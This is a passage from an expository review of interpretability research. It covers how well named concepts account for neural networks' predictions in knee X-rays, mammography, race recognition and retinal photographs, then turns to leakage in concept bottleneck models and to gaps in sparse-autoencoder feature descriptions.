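Having only five levels explains little of the grade's disadvantage in predicting pain. A five-level scale can't distinguish two knees within the same level, but this usually loses little information. If severity varies evenly along a scale, sorting it into five equal bands keeps 1 − 1/5² = 96% of its variance. The researchers checked this by sorting the network's predictions into five groups of the same sizes as the five grades. The R² for pain fell only from 0.16 to 0.15, still well above the grade's 0.10.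 The sorted predictions matched the grade for only 49% of knees, so the network was ranking knees differently, not just more finely.

Merging several findings into one number can lower a surrogate's R² much more. Suppose bone spurs and joint-space narrowing vary independently and by the same amount, and a grade adds them up. If a network's prediction depends on narrowing alone, a surrogate given only the grade has an R² of 0.5, because half of the variation in the grade comes from spurs. A surrogate given narrowing as a separate finding has an R² of 1. An analyst with only the grade would find a gap of 0.5 and might wrongly conclude that the network was using a feature with no medical name.

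Radiologists scored most of the 18 extra findings only for people who had developed clear osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some point in the study. The researchers entered zero for everyone else, so a small spur in otherwise healthy knees counted as no spur. *An explainable ResNet50-BiLSTM-attention framework with spatial token modeling and imbalance-aware learning* notes that readers also disagree about neighbouring grades. This disagreement lowers the R² further. Some of the remaining 0.27 may therefore reflect ordinary findings that nobody recorded carefully enough.

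Better records might not close this gap, however. For about a fifth of the observations, radiologists had also scored MRI scans for damage to bone marrow, cartilage and meniscus. In that group, the MRI and X-ray findings together had an R² of 0.16 for pain, compared with 0.20 for the network's predictions from the X-ray alone.

The choice of measure could affect treatment, because surgeons are more likely to replace a knee that has a high grade. The researchers simulated a rule that made knees eligible for surgery if they had both severe pain and severe damage. When the grade measured damage, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified. This rose to 22% when they used the network's prediction instead, with a cutoff chosen to keep the total number of knees counted as severely damaged the same. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they did not observe surgeons' decisions or patients'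 outcomes.

### What a breast cancer model sees in two breasts

The Mirai network estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from the four standard mammograms, two of each breast. Doctors have long estimated this risk from named facts such as age and family history. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Imaging Biomarker Based on Mammography for Breast Cancer Risk Prediction* compared two models that use such facts with an image network that performed about as well as Mirai. The two models had AUCs of 0.57 and 0.52, far below the image network's.

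The contrast is sometimes weaker. *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis* describes an earlier test by Mirai's developers, in which a simple model of clinical risk factors had an AUC of 0.67 and an image network had 0.68. Combining the two gave 0.70. Clinical facts can therefore predict cancer about as well as a network without accounting for the network's predictions, because the two may be right about different women.

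*AsymMirai* (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024) tested how Mirai responds to mirrored mammograms. Mirai needs images of both breasts, but some public collections have only one. When the researchers filled in the missing side with a mirror image, Mirai gave uniformly low risks. They then mirrored the images in complete examinations, and the risks were again low, even for women with lesions that needed attention. This suggests that Mirai relies on differences between the breasts. As with the generated faces in the bail study, the evidence is stronger than a correlation, but it is not conclusive, because Mirai had presumably never seen a perfectly symmetrical pair in training and might respond oddly to one.

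They then built AsymMirai, which can use nothing but differences between the two sides. It keeps Mirai's image-processing layers and replaces the rest of the network with a short calculation:

1. At each location, compare the activations for the left breast with those for the right.
2. In each of the two views, find the small window where they differ most.
3. Average the two largest differences to get the risk score.

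On 41,988 screening examinations, AsymMirai's scores had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.70 with Mirai's, depending on how many years ahead Mirai was predicting. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that left–right difference is a key to Mirai's reasoning. But squaring the correlation gives an R² of only 0.47 to 0.49, which leaves about half of the variation in Mirai's scores unexplained. The gap looks much smaller when measured by accuracy. AsymMirai's AUC for cancer within five years was 0.66 and Mirai's was 0.71, so AsymMirai recovered 76% of Mirai's advantage over guessing (0.16 / 0.21).

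AsymMirai might have matched Mirai more closely if its developers had trained it to do so. They trained it on cancer diagnoses instead, as *Mammo-FM* (2025) points out. *Mammo-FM* presents a model with a similar design that learns partly from Mirai's predictions, which is closer to distillation.

"Left–right difference" is also an unusual named concept because it names the comparison the model makes but not the features it compares. AsymMirai compares Mirai's internal activations for the two breasts, and most of those activations have no names. A radiologist can see where the breasts differ most but can't tell from the score whether they differ in density, texture or something else. Donnelly and colleagues note that this difference is related to the asymmetry radiologists report but is not the same thing.

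Seeing the location is still useful. Some of AsymMirai's false alarms came from a badly positioned breast, or from an image that showed only one of a woman's two implants. Mirai rated the woman with the implants as low risk but made the same mistake as AsymMirai in two other examples. Donnelly and colleagues write that they cannot explain Mirai's decision when the two models disagree.

### How AsymMirai has fared

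Other developers quickly adopted the idea. *VMRA-MaR* (2025), for example, adds a comparison of the two breasts to a model that follows women over several years. AsymMirai has done less well as an explanation of Mirai. *SideAge-RiskNet* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the published versions of both models. The AUCs below are averages over predictions for one to five years.

| Test | Mirai | AsymMirai | Share of Mirai's advantage over guessing |
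|---|---|---|---|
| Donnelly and colleagues, Emory data | 0.75 | 0.70 | 80% |
| Ding and colleagues, Emory data | 0.74 | 0.66 | 66% |
| Ding and colleagues, Cedars-Sinai data | 0.65 | 0.59 | 59% |

The Cedars-Sinai test included only 248 examinations, so its figures are imprecise. Both Emory tests drew on the same large collection, and the share may be lower in the second partly because the tests had different rules for including examinations. For example, Ding and colleagues left out cancers diagnosed within 30 days. Still, both new results suggest a larger gap than the original paper reported.

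Ding and colleagues also tried to describe the difference between the breasts in terms people can understand. They trained a network to estimate the age of each breast from its mammograms. The two estimates differed more in women who later developed cancer than in women who did not, and the breast that developed the cancer tended to look older. Adding these estimates to a model that already used the images and clinical facts barely raised its average AUC on the Emory data, from 0.816 to 0.817, so "one breast looks older" may describe something the model had already detected.

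The other half of the variation in Mirai's predictions may come partly from image features described in *Revealing Mammographic Phenotypes in Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Models*. Jia, Xu and colleagues (2026) cut mammograms from 47,174 patients into small patches and grouped the patches by Mirai's activations. They then fitted a simple model that predicted cancer risk from the share of each group in a woman's breast tissue. In the groups that raised the predicted risk most, some patches showed dense tissue, scattered specks of calcium, or line patterns like those radiologists call architectural distortion. Others showed clips left by biopsies, or markers that staff place on the skin.

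Radiologists have names for all of these. A clip is a poor reason for a high risk score, though, because it shows that a doctor once found something worth sampling and isn't a property of the tissue. The audit shows that Mirai's image layers distinguish such patches and that the patches help to predict risk, but not how much Mirai's final score depends on them. Radiologists summarise the density of a whole breast in one category, which may have hidden some of the tissue patterns. Jia and colleagues argue that local patterns carry information about risk beyond that category.

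The equipment may also affect how well the model performs. In *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk*, a study of Mexican women, Mirai ranked patients better on one manufacturer's machines than on another's (0.63 against 0.55 on a measure similar to AUC). The uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Race in scans, with the known correlates ruled out one by one

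Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that neural networks can identify a patient's race from a scan, which radiologists generally believed nobody could do. They used patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category, not a biological one. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, including images from hospitals outside the training data, and 0.81 on mammograms.

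The researchers listed properties that might reveal a patient's race and tested how well each could predict race without the image. They did not fit a surrogate model to the networks' outputs.

| Named properties | AUC for race | Network's AUC on the images |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 | above 0.9 |
| Diagnoses | up to 0.61 | above 0.9 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body size together | 0.65 | above 0.95 |
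| Breast density | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |

On chest X-rays, the combined properties account for at most (0.65 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5) = 33% of the network's advantage over guessing. For mammograms, density and age account for 35%.

These variables are coarse, like the knee grade. Body mass index doesn't describe the shape of a chest, and a diagnosis of heart disease doesn't describe the outline of the heart. Gichoya and colleagues partly addressed this by testing the networks on people who were alike in these respects. Among people with similar body mass index, the AUC was still 0.92 to 0.99, and among patients whose X-rays showed no disease it was about 0.94. But a network trained on images with an equal distribution of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. Balancing the data may have left too few images to learn from, or the network may depend on disease more than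 the other tests suggest.

The researchers also damaged the images to find out where the information was. One filter removed everything except fine detail, until the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, and the network still performed well. Blurring and noise lowered the AUC, but it stayed above 0.5. In most cases, the network did nearly as well with one ninth of the picture as with the whole. Removing the brightest parts, where bone shows up, made little difference, and so did training on images from a single hospital or type of machine.

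The team could not isolate any feature responsible. The information survives in almost any part of the picture, at fine and coarse scales, so it could come from many weak, redundant cues or from one diffuse property, such as a slight difference in exposure or in how tissue absorbs X-rays. The single-machine test makes differences between machines a less likely explanation, but staff can use the same machine differently for different patients.

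Two other results suggest that networks cannot always predict race well from medical images. Gichoya and colleagues cite a study of 1,296 chest X-rays in which the AUC for sensitive attributes such as race was only 0.66. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well, even at other hospitals, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize to other hospitals. Known differences between the groups of patients accounted for most of the networks' ability to predict race in this study, but ultrasound images differ too much from X-rays for this to explain the X-ray results.

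The race results complicate the knee study. A network that can recognise race from an X-ray could predict more pain for Black patients without finding anything wrong with their knees, and so appear to explain the disparity. The researchers reported that their predictions were related to pain within each racial group, but that doesn't rule out some contribution from race. They also trained a network without any Black patients, which is a better test because it couldn't learn that Black patients report more pain. This network reduced the disparity by about 20%, 2.3 times as much as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large mixed groups reduced it about 4.9 times as much as the grade. At least 20% of the disparity therefore seems to reflect something visible in the knee. The mixed networks' additional reduction might come from kinds of damage that are more common among Black patients,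 as the researchers think, or partly from recognising race.

### Sex in photographs of the retina

In 2018 a neural network distinguished men from women in photographs of the back of the eye with an AUC of 0.97. This surprised ophthalmologists, who had never been able to do it themselves. They proposed explanations ranging from the position of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, to traces of mascara.

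Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, trained a similar network, which was right 82.9% of the time, and used it to test several ideas. In most women, each cell uses only one of two X chromosomes, which might leave a pattern in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and should lack that pattern, but the network classified 33 of 36 such women as female. The researchers also measured the size and position of the optic disc and of the fovea, the point of sharpest vision, in 15,000 photographs, but these measurements separated the sexes poorly.

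Dieck and colleagues covered parts of the picture and found that the network's answer changed most when they covered the area around the optic disc. In that area, they noticed that the angles between the main blood vessels differed between men and women. They then taught this difference to 210 people in an online quiz with 50 practice photographs and 50 test photographs. The average score was 54%, barely above guessing, and the best participants reached about 70%. The researchers concluded that the network used further features that were "unknown or even unconceivable to us".

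Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026) report in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* that a weighted combination of 42 measurements from fundus photographs identifies sex with 80.4% accuracy in people over 40. Six of the measurements describe the vessels' angles, the shape of the optic disc and its position relative to the fovea. The other 36 describe colour in nine small regions. Women's optic discs are more oval than men's, their vessels run closer to the fovea, and the area around the disc is slightly greener.

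Yamashita and colleagues think their measurements still miss something because they credit AI with "97% accuracy", but the 97% is an AUC, and accuracy is usually lower. A network described in *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* had an AUC of 0.93 but an accuracy of 86.5%, which fell to 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere. The 42 measurements would recover 65% of a network's advantage over guessing if its accuracy were 97%, but 92% if it were 82.9%, the accuracy of Dieck and colleagues' network. Neither figure is a proper completeness score, because the studies used different people and Yamashita and colleagues excluded eyes whose features they could not measure. They also did not test whether their formula and a network judge the same eyes the same way.

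People who took the quiz knowing about one visible feature did poorly, while the formula, which combined many small differences, did well. Each difference has a name, but hardly anyone could judge 42 of them by eye and weigh them correctly. Networks may also rely on different subsets of these differences. Dieck and colleagues had adjusted their photographs to reduce colour differences, so their network probably used colour less than one trained on the originals would.

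### Different gaps call for different remedies

The four gaps seem to have different contents, though none of the studies has a full inventory.

| Prediction | Known findings tested | What they recovered | What researchers have found in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee pain | Grade and 18 other X-ray findings | 73% of variance in the network's predictions | Information about pain, source unidentified; inflammation and cartilage loss are candidates |
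| Breast cancer risk | Left–right differences | 47–49% of variance in Mirai's scores | Tissue patterns and artefacts such as biopsy clips are candidates |
| Race, chest X-rays | Age, sex, diagnoses, body size | At most a third of the advantage over guessing | A signal spread across the image, still unidentified |
| Sex, retina | 42 measurements of shape and colour | 80.4% accuracy, against 79–87% for networks on other photographs | Many small differences that people can measure but hardly see |

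Developers can cover biopsy clips and skin markers in the images, retrain the network and see whether its scores change. Radiologists can add a missing lesion to the list of findings they record. Neither remedy works for a signal that no one can locate. Gichoya and colleagues warn that removing information about race from medical images may be impossible, and recommend that developers instead measure how well a model performs for each racial group.

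## Can a completeness score be too high?

The coarse knee grade made a network look harder to explain than it was. A network can also look easier to explain than it is when the concept values come from a network's own predictions instead of from people. Such predictions are prone to leakage, which means they carry information that the concepts' names don't cover, and the completeness score then counts that information as part of the concepts.

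### How "grey wing, 0.73" can reveal the species

A network that predicts concepts usually gives each one a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of gulls, terns and cardinals, and the only concept in the vocabulary is "grey wing", which is true of the gulls and terns. Someone who knows only whether the wing is grey can identify every cardinal but has to guess between gull and tern, so the best possible accuracy is 2/3.

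Now suppose the network gives every gull a score of 0.73, every tern 0.91 and every cardinal 0.05. If a score above 0.5 counts as "yes", all of its concept predictions are correct. But a simple rule can also name every bird from the score alone. If the original network is always right, and guessing is right a third of the time, the completeness scores are

using the plain fact: (2/3 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.5

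using the network's score: (1 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 1

The extra 0.5 comes from the difference between 0.73 and 0.91, which doesn't tell us whether the wing is grey.

Networks learn such patterns because developers often train the concept predictions and the final answer together, minimising a weighted sum of the two errors. Lowering the gulls' scores to 0.73 adds a little to the concept error but removes all confusion between gulls and terns. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, showed this with artificial data in which the answer was "yes" if either of two concepts was present. When they gave the concept error a weight of only 0.01, the predictions for the first concept resembled the answer more than the concept.

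They also describe how leakage could mislead a doctor. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the model's concepts, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for grade. If a doctor then corrects the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to grade.

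In the bird example, even confirming a correct concept prediction can cause the network to misclassify the bird. When a person says that a concept is present, researchers often replace its score with a standard high value, such as the 95th percentile of the network's scores for that concept. Here that value is 0.91, so if someone confirms that a gull has grey wings, the network classifies it as a tern.

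Rounding the scores to yes or no should remove most of this information. In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024), rounding substantially reduced the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model of birds. Some leakage can survive rounding if the network's mistakes follow a pattern, such as wrongly predicting a black beak for every gull but for no tern. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz et al., 2025) describes leakage through yes-or-no predictions as weaker than leakage through unrounded scores. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) states the reverse, although both cite the same 2021 paper. The drop in accuracy after rounding fits the first account better.

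### A bird model that was supposed to decide from attributes

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested a concept bottleneck model that identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as the colours of different body parts. They used people's attribute labels to fit ELUDE's attribute-only surrogate to the model's answers. If the model had used the attributes as people understand them, the surrogate should have matched it closely, but it reproduced only 29.4% of the model's answers. When fitted to an ordinary network with no concept layer, the surrogate reproduced 26.6% of that network's answers.

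The surrogate also weighted the attributes differently from the model. On average, only two of the ten attributes that mattered most for a species were the same in both. Adding eight unlabelled features, each a combination of the model's 112 attribute scores, raised the match above 80%. In a smaller set of four features, some directions picked out single species, such as the roadrunner, for which the labelled attributes had reproduced none of the model's answers. The attribute scores apparently encoded the species itself.

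A completeness score for the same kind of model is very different. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that a bottleneck using its own predicted concept values identified 73.8% of birds in the same collection, compared with 74.9% for an ordinary network. Chance accuracy is 1 in 200, so the completeness score is 0.98.

Leakage probably explains part of the contrast between 0.98 and 29.4%, but the two figures also measure different things. The 0.98 is a comparison of accuracies, while 29.4% is how often the surrogate gives the same answer as the model. The figures also come from different models, and Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted their surrogate on only about 3,500 photographs, or 17 per species.

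The labels matter even more. Many researchers who use this collection give every photograph of a species the same attribute labels, as Marcou and colleagues describe. With such labels, a linear model can identify every species, so it would agree with a network at least as often as the network is right. A match of 29.4% therefore suggests that Ramaswamy and colleagues used labels for individual photographs. Those labels are less reliable, partly because some body parts are hidden. Errors in them would lower the match even without leakage.

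Shared labels cause the opposite problem. They train a network to predict the tail pattern of a bird whose tail is outside the picture, which it can do well only by inferring the pattern from the rest of the bird, perhaps by recognising the species. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment in which concept bottleneck models still predicted values for a concept after researchers covered the part of each picture that showed it.

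The fairest comparison is between 29.4% and 26.6%, because both surrogates had the same labels and photographs. The difference is about 32 of roughly 1,160 test photographs, which could be partly chance. Building a model around named attributes made little difference to how well those attributes reproduced its answers.

### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure is surplus accuracy:

surplus = model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts

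with negative values counted as zero. A model that really decides from the concepts can't beat the best use of their true values. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* applies this to pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories, with eight concepts that can't tell a T-shirt from a pullover because both are simply "tops". The true concepts allow an accuracy of 60%. An ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 91.2%, a surplus of 31 points, and a network without concepts reached 92.7%. The completeness score would be 0.98 with the predicted concepts and 0.60 with the true ones.

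As people's corrections replaced more of the predicted values in this test, the bottleneck's accuracy fell towards 60%. The surplus also depended on the model's design. In a different bottleneck, it was 30.3 points. Making mutually exclusive concepts share a fixed total score reduced it to 7.6 points on average, with large differences between training runs. Letting each class depend only on the concepts relevant to it reduced the surplus to zero.

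Surplus accuracy can miss leakage completely. On the bird collection, the true concepts give 100% accuracy under the shared labels, so no model can have a surplus. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used this collection, more than used any other.

Parisini and colleagues instead measure information, which doesn't require the model to beat a ceiling. They distinguish two quantities:

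- Concept-task leakage is the information that a predicted concept carries about the answer beyond what the true concept carries.
- Inter-concept leakage is the information that a predicted concept carries about another concept beyond what the true values of the two reveal about each other.

In the example with three birds, identifying the species takes log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of information. Knowing whether the wing is grey still leaves a one-bit choice between gull and tern in two thirds of cases, so it supplies only 1.58 − 0.67 = 0.92 bits. The network's "grey wing" score supplies all 1.58 bits, so the concept-task leakage is the remaining 0.67 bits. If the vocabulary also included "forked tail", which is true only of the terns, the "grey wing" score would also reveal whether the tail is forked, which would be inter-concept leakage.

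Parisini and colleagues found that, in their tests, these two measures predicted how models respond to corrected concepts better than earlier measures did. They also found that leakage can come from a missing concept, from too little weight on concept errors, or from giving each concept more than one number. Leakage can also occur when the model's final step is too simple. For example, if the answer is an exclusive-or and the final step is a weighted sum, training rewards the network for putting the answer into the concept scores.

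Leaked information is hard to estimate. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the answer from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. They estimate the leakage as the reduction in uncertainty about the answer from the first classifier to the second. They tested this on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage, and the estimates generally rose and fell with it. The estimates were also higher with 50 concepts than with 200. In some small samples the estimate was negative, which is impossible for a quantity of information.

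Another approach is to measure how much the concept representations reveal about properties deliberately left off the list. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) measured the share of uncertainty about these properties that the representations removed, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. They also built a strict bottleneck, which penalises any part of a concept's representation that can't be predicted from the concept's true value. In the bird example, this penalty would push the gulls and terns towards the same score for "grey wing". The table gives their results for the strictest setting.

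| Pictures | Unlisted information, ordinary network | Unlisted information, concept bottleneck | Unlisted information, strict bottleneck | Accuracy, concept bottleneck | Accuracy, strict bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm holding objects | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Computer-drawn shapes | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Ten everyday categories | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
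| Birds | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the first two collections, every model predicted the listed concepts with 100% accuracy. An auditor who checked only those predictions would have missed that most of the bottleneck's accuracy depended on information outside the vocabulary. The representations also held information that was useless for the task, such as the orientation of the computer-drawn shapes.

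The small drops in the last three rows are harder to interpret. On the everyday categories, the strict bottleneck kept nearly all of the information outside the listed concepts, so its 70.5% doesn't show how well the concepts would do alone. Another design that turns the concepts into yes-or-no values before making a prediction reached 62.3%.

### Meaningless words as concepts

If a list of concepts explains a model because of what the words mean, replacing them with random concepts should ruin the result. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) reports this test on the same ten everyday categories. Two existing designs, one of them by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, reached about 91% accuracy with sensible concepts, using around 57 for each category. A bottleneck of this kind still reached 89.2% with random concepts, which is about 98% of the sensible concepts' improvement over guessing.

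The likely reason is the one Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar gave for random directions. A few dozen random concepts are apparently enough to separate ten categories.

One proposed remedy is to limit how many concepts a model can use for each answer, since fewer scores can carry less hidden information. The model in *Concept Flow Models* arranges its concepts in a hierarchy and uses about 7 per category. Its accuracy was 91.6% with sensible concepts and 76.5% with random ones, a gap of 15 points instead of 2. The limit helped, although the hierarchy may have contributed too. But random concepts still scored far above the 10% expected from guessing, and gave about 81% of the improvement over guessing that sensible concepts gave.

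A limit can fail altogether if the concept labels already contain the answer. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaced the names of bird attributes with phrases such as "bird pizza", made by putting "bird" in front of a random word. In one of the methods it tested, each concept belongs to particular species, and the labelling program looks for it only in photographs of those species. If "bird pizza" belongs only to cardinals, no other bird can receive the label, so the phrase becomes another name for "cardinal". The paper gives examples in which a model using this method predicted the species correctly from just one or two random phrases. The researchers also built a version that looks for every concept in every photograph, which prevents this.

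Machine-made vocabularies can leak even when their words make sense. Skirzyński and colleagues tested this with pictures of two types of fictional robots, knowing the exact rule that separated them. When a concept bottleneck model used the seven concepts in the rule, replacing all its uncertain concept predictions with the true values raised its accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. When it used 12 concepts written by a language model, correcting uncertain predictions lowered its accuracy from 72.7% to 64.1%.

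To find out why, they replaced the scores with the model's own answers, so that 0.73 became "yes". This didn't change which concepts the model marked as present, but it lowered accuracy by about as much as using the true values had. The models must therefore have relied on the exact scores. The same drop appeared on two real datasets. The test needs no human labels, so researchers could run it on almost any model before reporting a completeness score.

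Some results in earlier sections are more exposed to this problem than others. The surrogates for the knee and bail networks used findings and ratings recorded by people, so information hidden in a network's concept scores can't have raised their R². Yuksekgonul and colleagues computed concept scores from the network's activations, so some of the accuracy they credited to their 170 concepts may have come from leakage.

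### A defence of leakage

Most researchers in this field treat leakage as a defect. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary. Real vocabularies are nearly always incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept in advance. A model restricted to an incomplete vocabulary will often be wrong, and people may then refuse to use it. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) accepts controlled leakage about the answer when concepts are missing, but rejects leakage between concepts.

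Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the vocabulary lacks and the information about each named concept stays in a separate part of the representation, where a person can correct it without disturbing the rest. To encourage this, developers can penalize the model during training for wrong answers it gives when all its concepts are set to their true values.

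The main experiment used only 22 of the 112 bird attributes. A model restricted to those concepts identified 47.6% of birds. A leaky model, which also had 500 unlabelled activations and was trained with the penalty, identified 73.3%. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, and the leaky model responded better to human corrections. They shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, compared with 4.5 for two restricted models trained from different starting points. When the leaky model was trained without the penalty, it shared only 2.0 with the restricted model.

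This is good evidence that a leaky model can be accurate and still respond sensibly to corrections, but it doesn't show that the 22 concepts account for the model's answers. The five largest weights may belong to named concepts while 500 small ones together determine the answer in many cases. The restricted model's accuracy on birds was 25.7 percentage points lower, so the unlabelled activations clearly matter.

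Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no concept-based model with an incomplete vocabulary can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. That seems too strong for a model that first turns its concepts into yes-or-no values, because its final answer follows from those values even when the answer is wrong. The incomplete vocabulary makes such a model less accurate, and a completeness score is supposed to detect that loss of accuracy.

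However, missing words may not be the main cause of that loss. Marcou and colleagues used the same procedure to cut the bird vocabulary to 22 concepts. A linear model given the true values of those concepts identified 84.9% of birds, but one that had to predict the values from the photographs and round them identified only 47.9%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from mistakes in recognising listed attributes. Leakage can compensate for those mistakes as well as for missing words. If the ceiling is 84.9%, Espinosa Zarlenga's leaky model, at 73.3%, would have no surplus accuracy, despite its 500 unlabelled activations.

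### Keeping the extra information separate

Researchers can keep the accuracy that leakage provides and still measure what the concepts contribute if they give the extra information a separate channel. On the clothing pictures, the model proposed in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reached 92.4% accuracy with such a channel and 57.1% without it. The ordinary bottleneck was almost as accurate as the model with the channel, but its 31 points of leakage were hidden in scores labelled "tops" and "shoes".

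Marcou and colleagues tested their remainder-based model on animals, with the number of concepts cut from 85 to 9. Its accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 92.5% for an ordinary network and 76.2% for a linear model given the true values of the nine concepts. With 50 kinds of animal, the completeness score would be 0.99 with the remainder included and 0.82 for the true concepts alone. The second figure is the better measure of how much the nine concepts account for.

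A model can still rely mostly on a separate channel instead of its concepts. When Marcou and colleagues enlarged the remainder from 20 variables to 500 and trained without a penalty like Espinosa Zarlenga's, correcting the concepts barely changed the model's accuracy on birds. With such a penalty, corrections worked about equally well at both sizes.

Using true concept values doesn't guarantee a sound score either. For the 22 bird concepts, the true values would give a completeness score of 1.31, because the linear model that used them was far more accurate than the ordinary network, which identified 64.8% of birds. The shared labels gave the linear model facts about each species that a photograph may not show. To avoid this, researchers would need people to record what is visible in each photograph, with enough people per photograph that their mistakes don't lower the score instead.

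## Does a larger vocabulary close the gap?

In most measurements so far, people chose the vocabulary. It rarely held more than a few hundred concepts, because someone had to define each one and often label the cases by hand. Machines can now do both jobs. One program picks out thousands or millions of recurring patterns in a network's activity, and a language model writes a description of each. A list that long should leave out very little, but the descriptions may not be detailed enough, and a person can't read them all.

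### Features that start without names

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its first half turns the activations at one layer into a much longer list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Its second half rebuilds the activations from that list:

activations ≈ constant + f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + …

Here d₁ is the direction for feature 1 and f₁ is how strongly that feature is active. Each direction resembles the one Kim and colleagues built for "striped", except that nobody chose its meaning beforehand. Training rewards accurate rebuilding while allowing only a few features to be active at a time.

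Some of these autoencoders have millions of features, too many for people to inspect one by one. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source pipeline in which a language model writes and scores descriptions of the features. To write a description, the model reads passages in which the feature is active and summarises what they have in common, for example "male pronouns".

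The reconstruction gap is what a model loses when it runs on the rebuilt activations. The description gap is the further loss when the feature values come from a reader who has seen only the descriptions. Adding features usually narrows the reconstruction gap but can widen the description gap.

### The reconstruction gap

Researchers measure the damage by the model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next word a higher probability. They often report the share of loss recovered, using a model with that layer set to zero as the baseline. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.2, which rises to 10 with the layer at zero and to 3.6 with the autoencoder in place. The share recovered is (10 − 3.6) / (10 − 3.2) = 94%. This score looks excellent only because setting a whole layer to zero raises the loss so much.

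Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, suggested measuring instead how much training the model had in effect lost. He estimated that a model with one of the best autoencoders of the time inserted at a single layer usually predicted text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao, who had worked on large sparse autoencoders, largely agreed and called the usual percentages misleadingly large. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that converting to computing power is hard to do properly.

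One way to avoid this gap is to describe the network's own neurons, because then nothing has to be reconstructed. Cammarata blames much of the field's pessimism about neurons on the design of one early image model, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With the same size and training data but ordinary improvements to the design, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

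Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for language models in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They find that neurons are sparse, can be described concisely and fire predictably. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous commentator testingthewaters (2026) cites their result that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. The commentator also cautions that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on models whose designs are secret. Even if they do, anyone who wants to understand the model still has to put what the neurons do into words.

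### Replacing features with their descriptions

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, measured the description gap directly. They took Pythia 160M, a small language model, and tried to make one block of its sixth layer run on written descriptions:

1. They trained a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates what a block does instead of rebuilding its activations. It had 32,768 features, of which 32 could be active at each word.
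2. A language model wrote a one-sentence description of every feature.
3. A second language model, Llama 3 8B, read a description and a passage and rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last word. It did this for every feature.
4. Paulo and Belrose rescaled the ratings, because Llama predicted high values far too often, and kept the 32 strongest.
5. They fed these values into the second half of the transcoder and let the rest of Pythia run as usual.

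They then compared the damaged model with earlier versions of Pythia, saved partway through its training.

| What does the work of the block | Pythia predicts text about as well as after |
|---|---|
| The original block | all of its training |
| The transcoder, with true feature values | 25% of its training |
| The transcoder, with values predicted from descriptions | 10–15% of its training |
| Nothing (output set to zero) | roughly the same, 10–15% |

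With the zeroed block as the baseline, the descriptions recovered almost none of what the block contributes. When Paulo and Belrose replaced only some of the features, starting with the best-described ones, the result was at most slightly better than setting those features to zero, and it was worse when they picked features at random. A sparse autoencoder on the same layer gave similar results.

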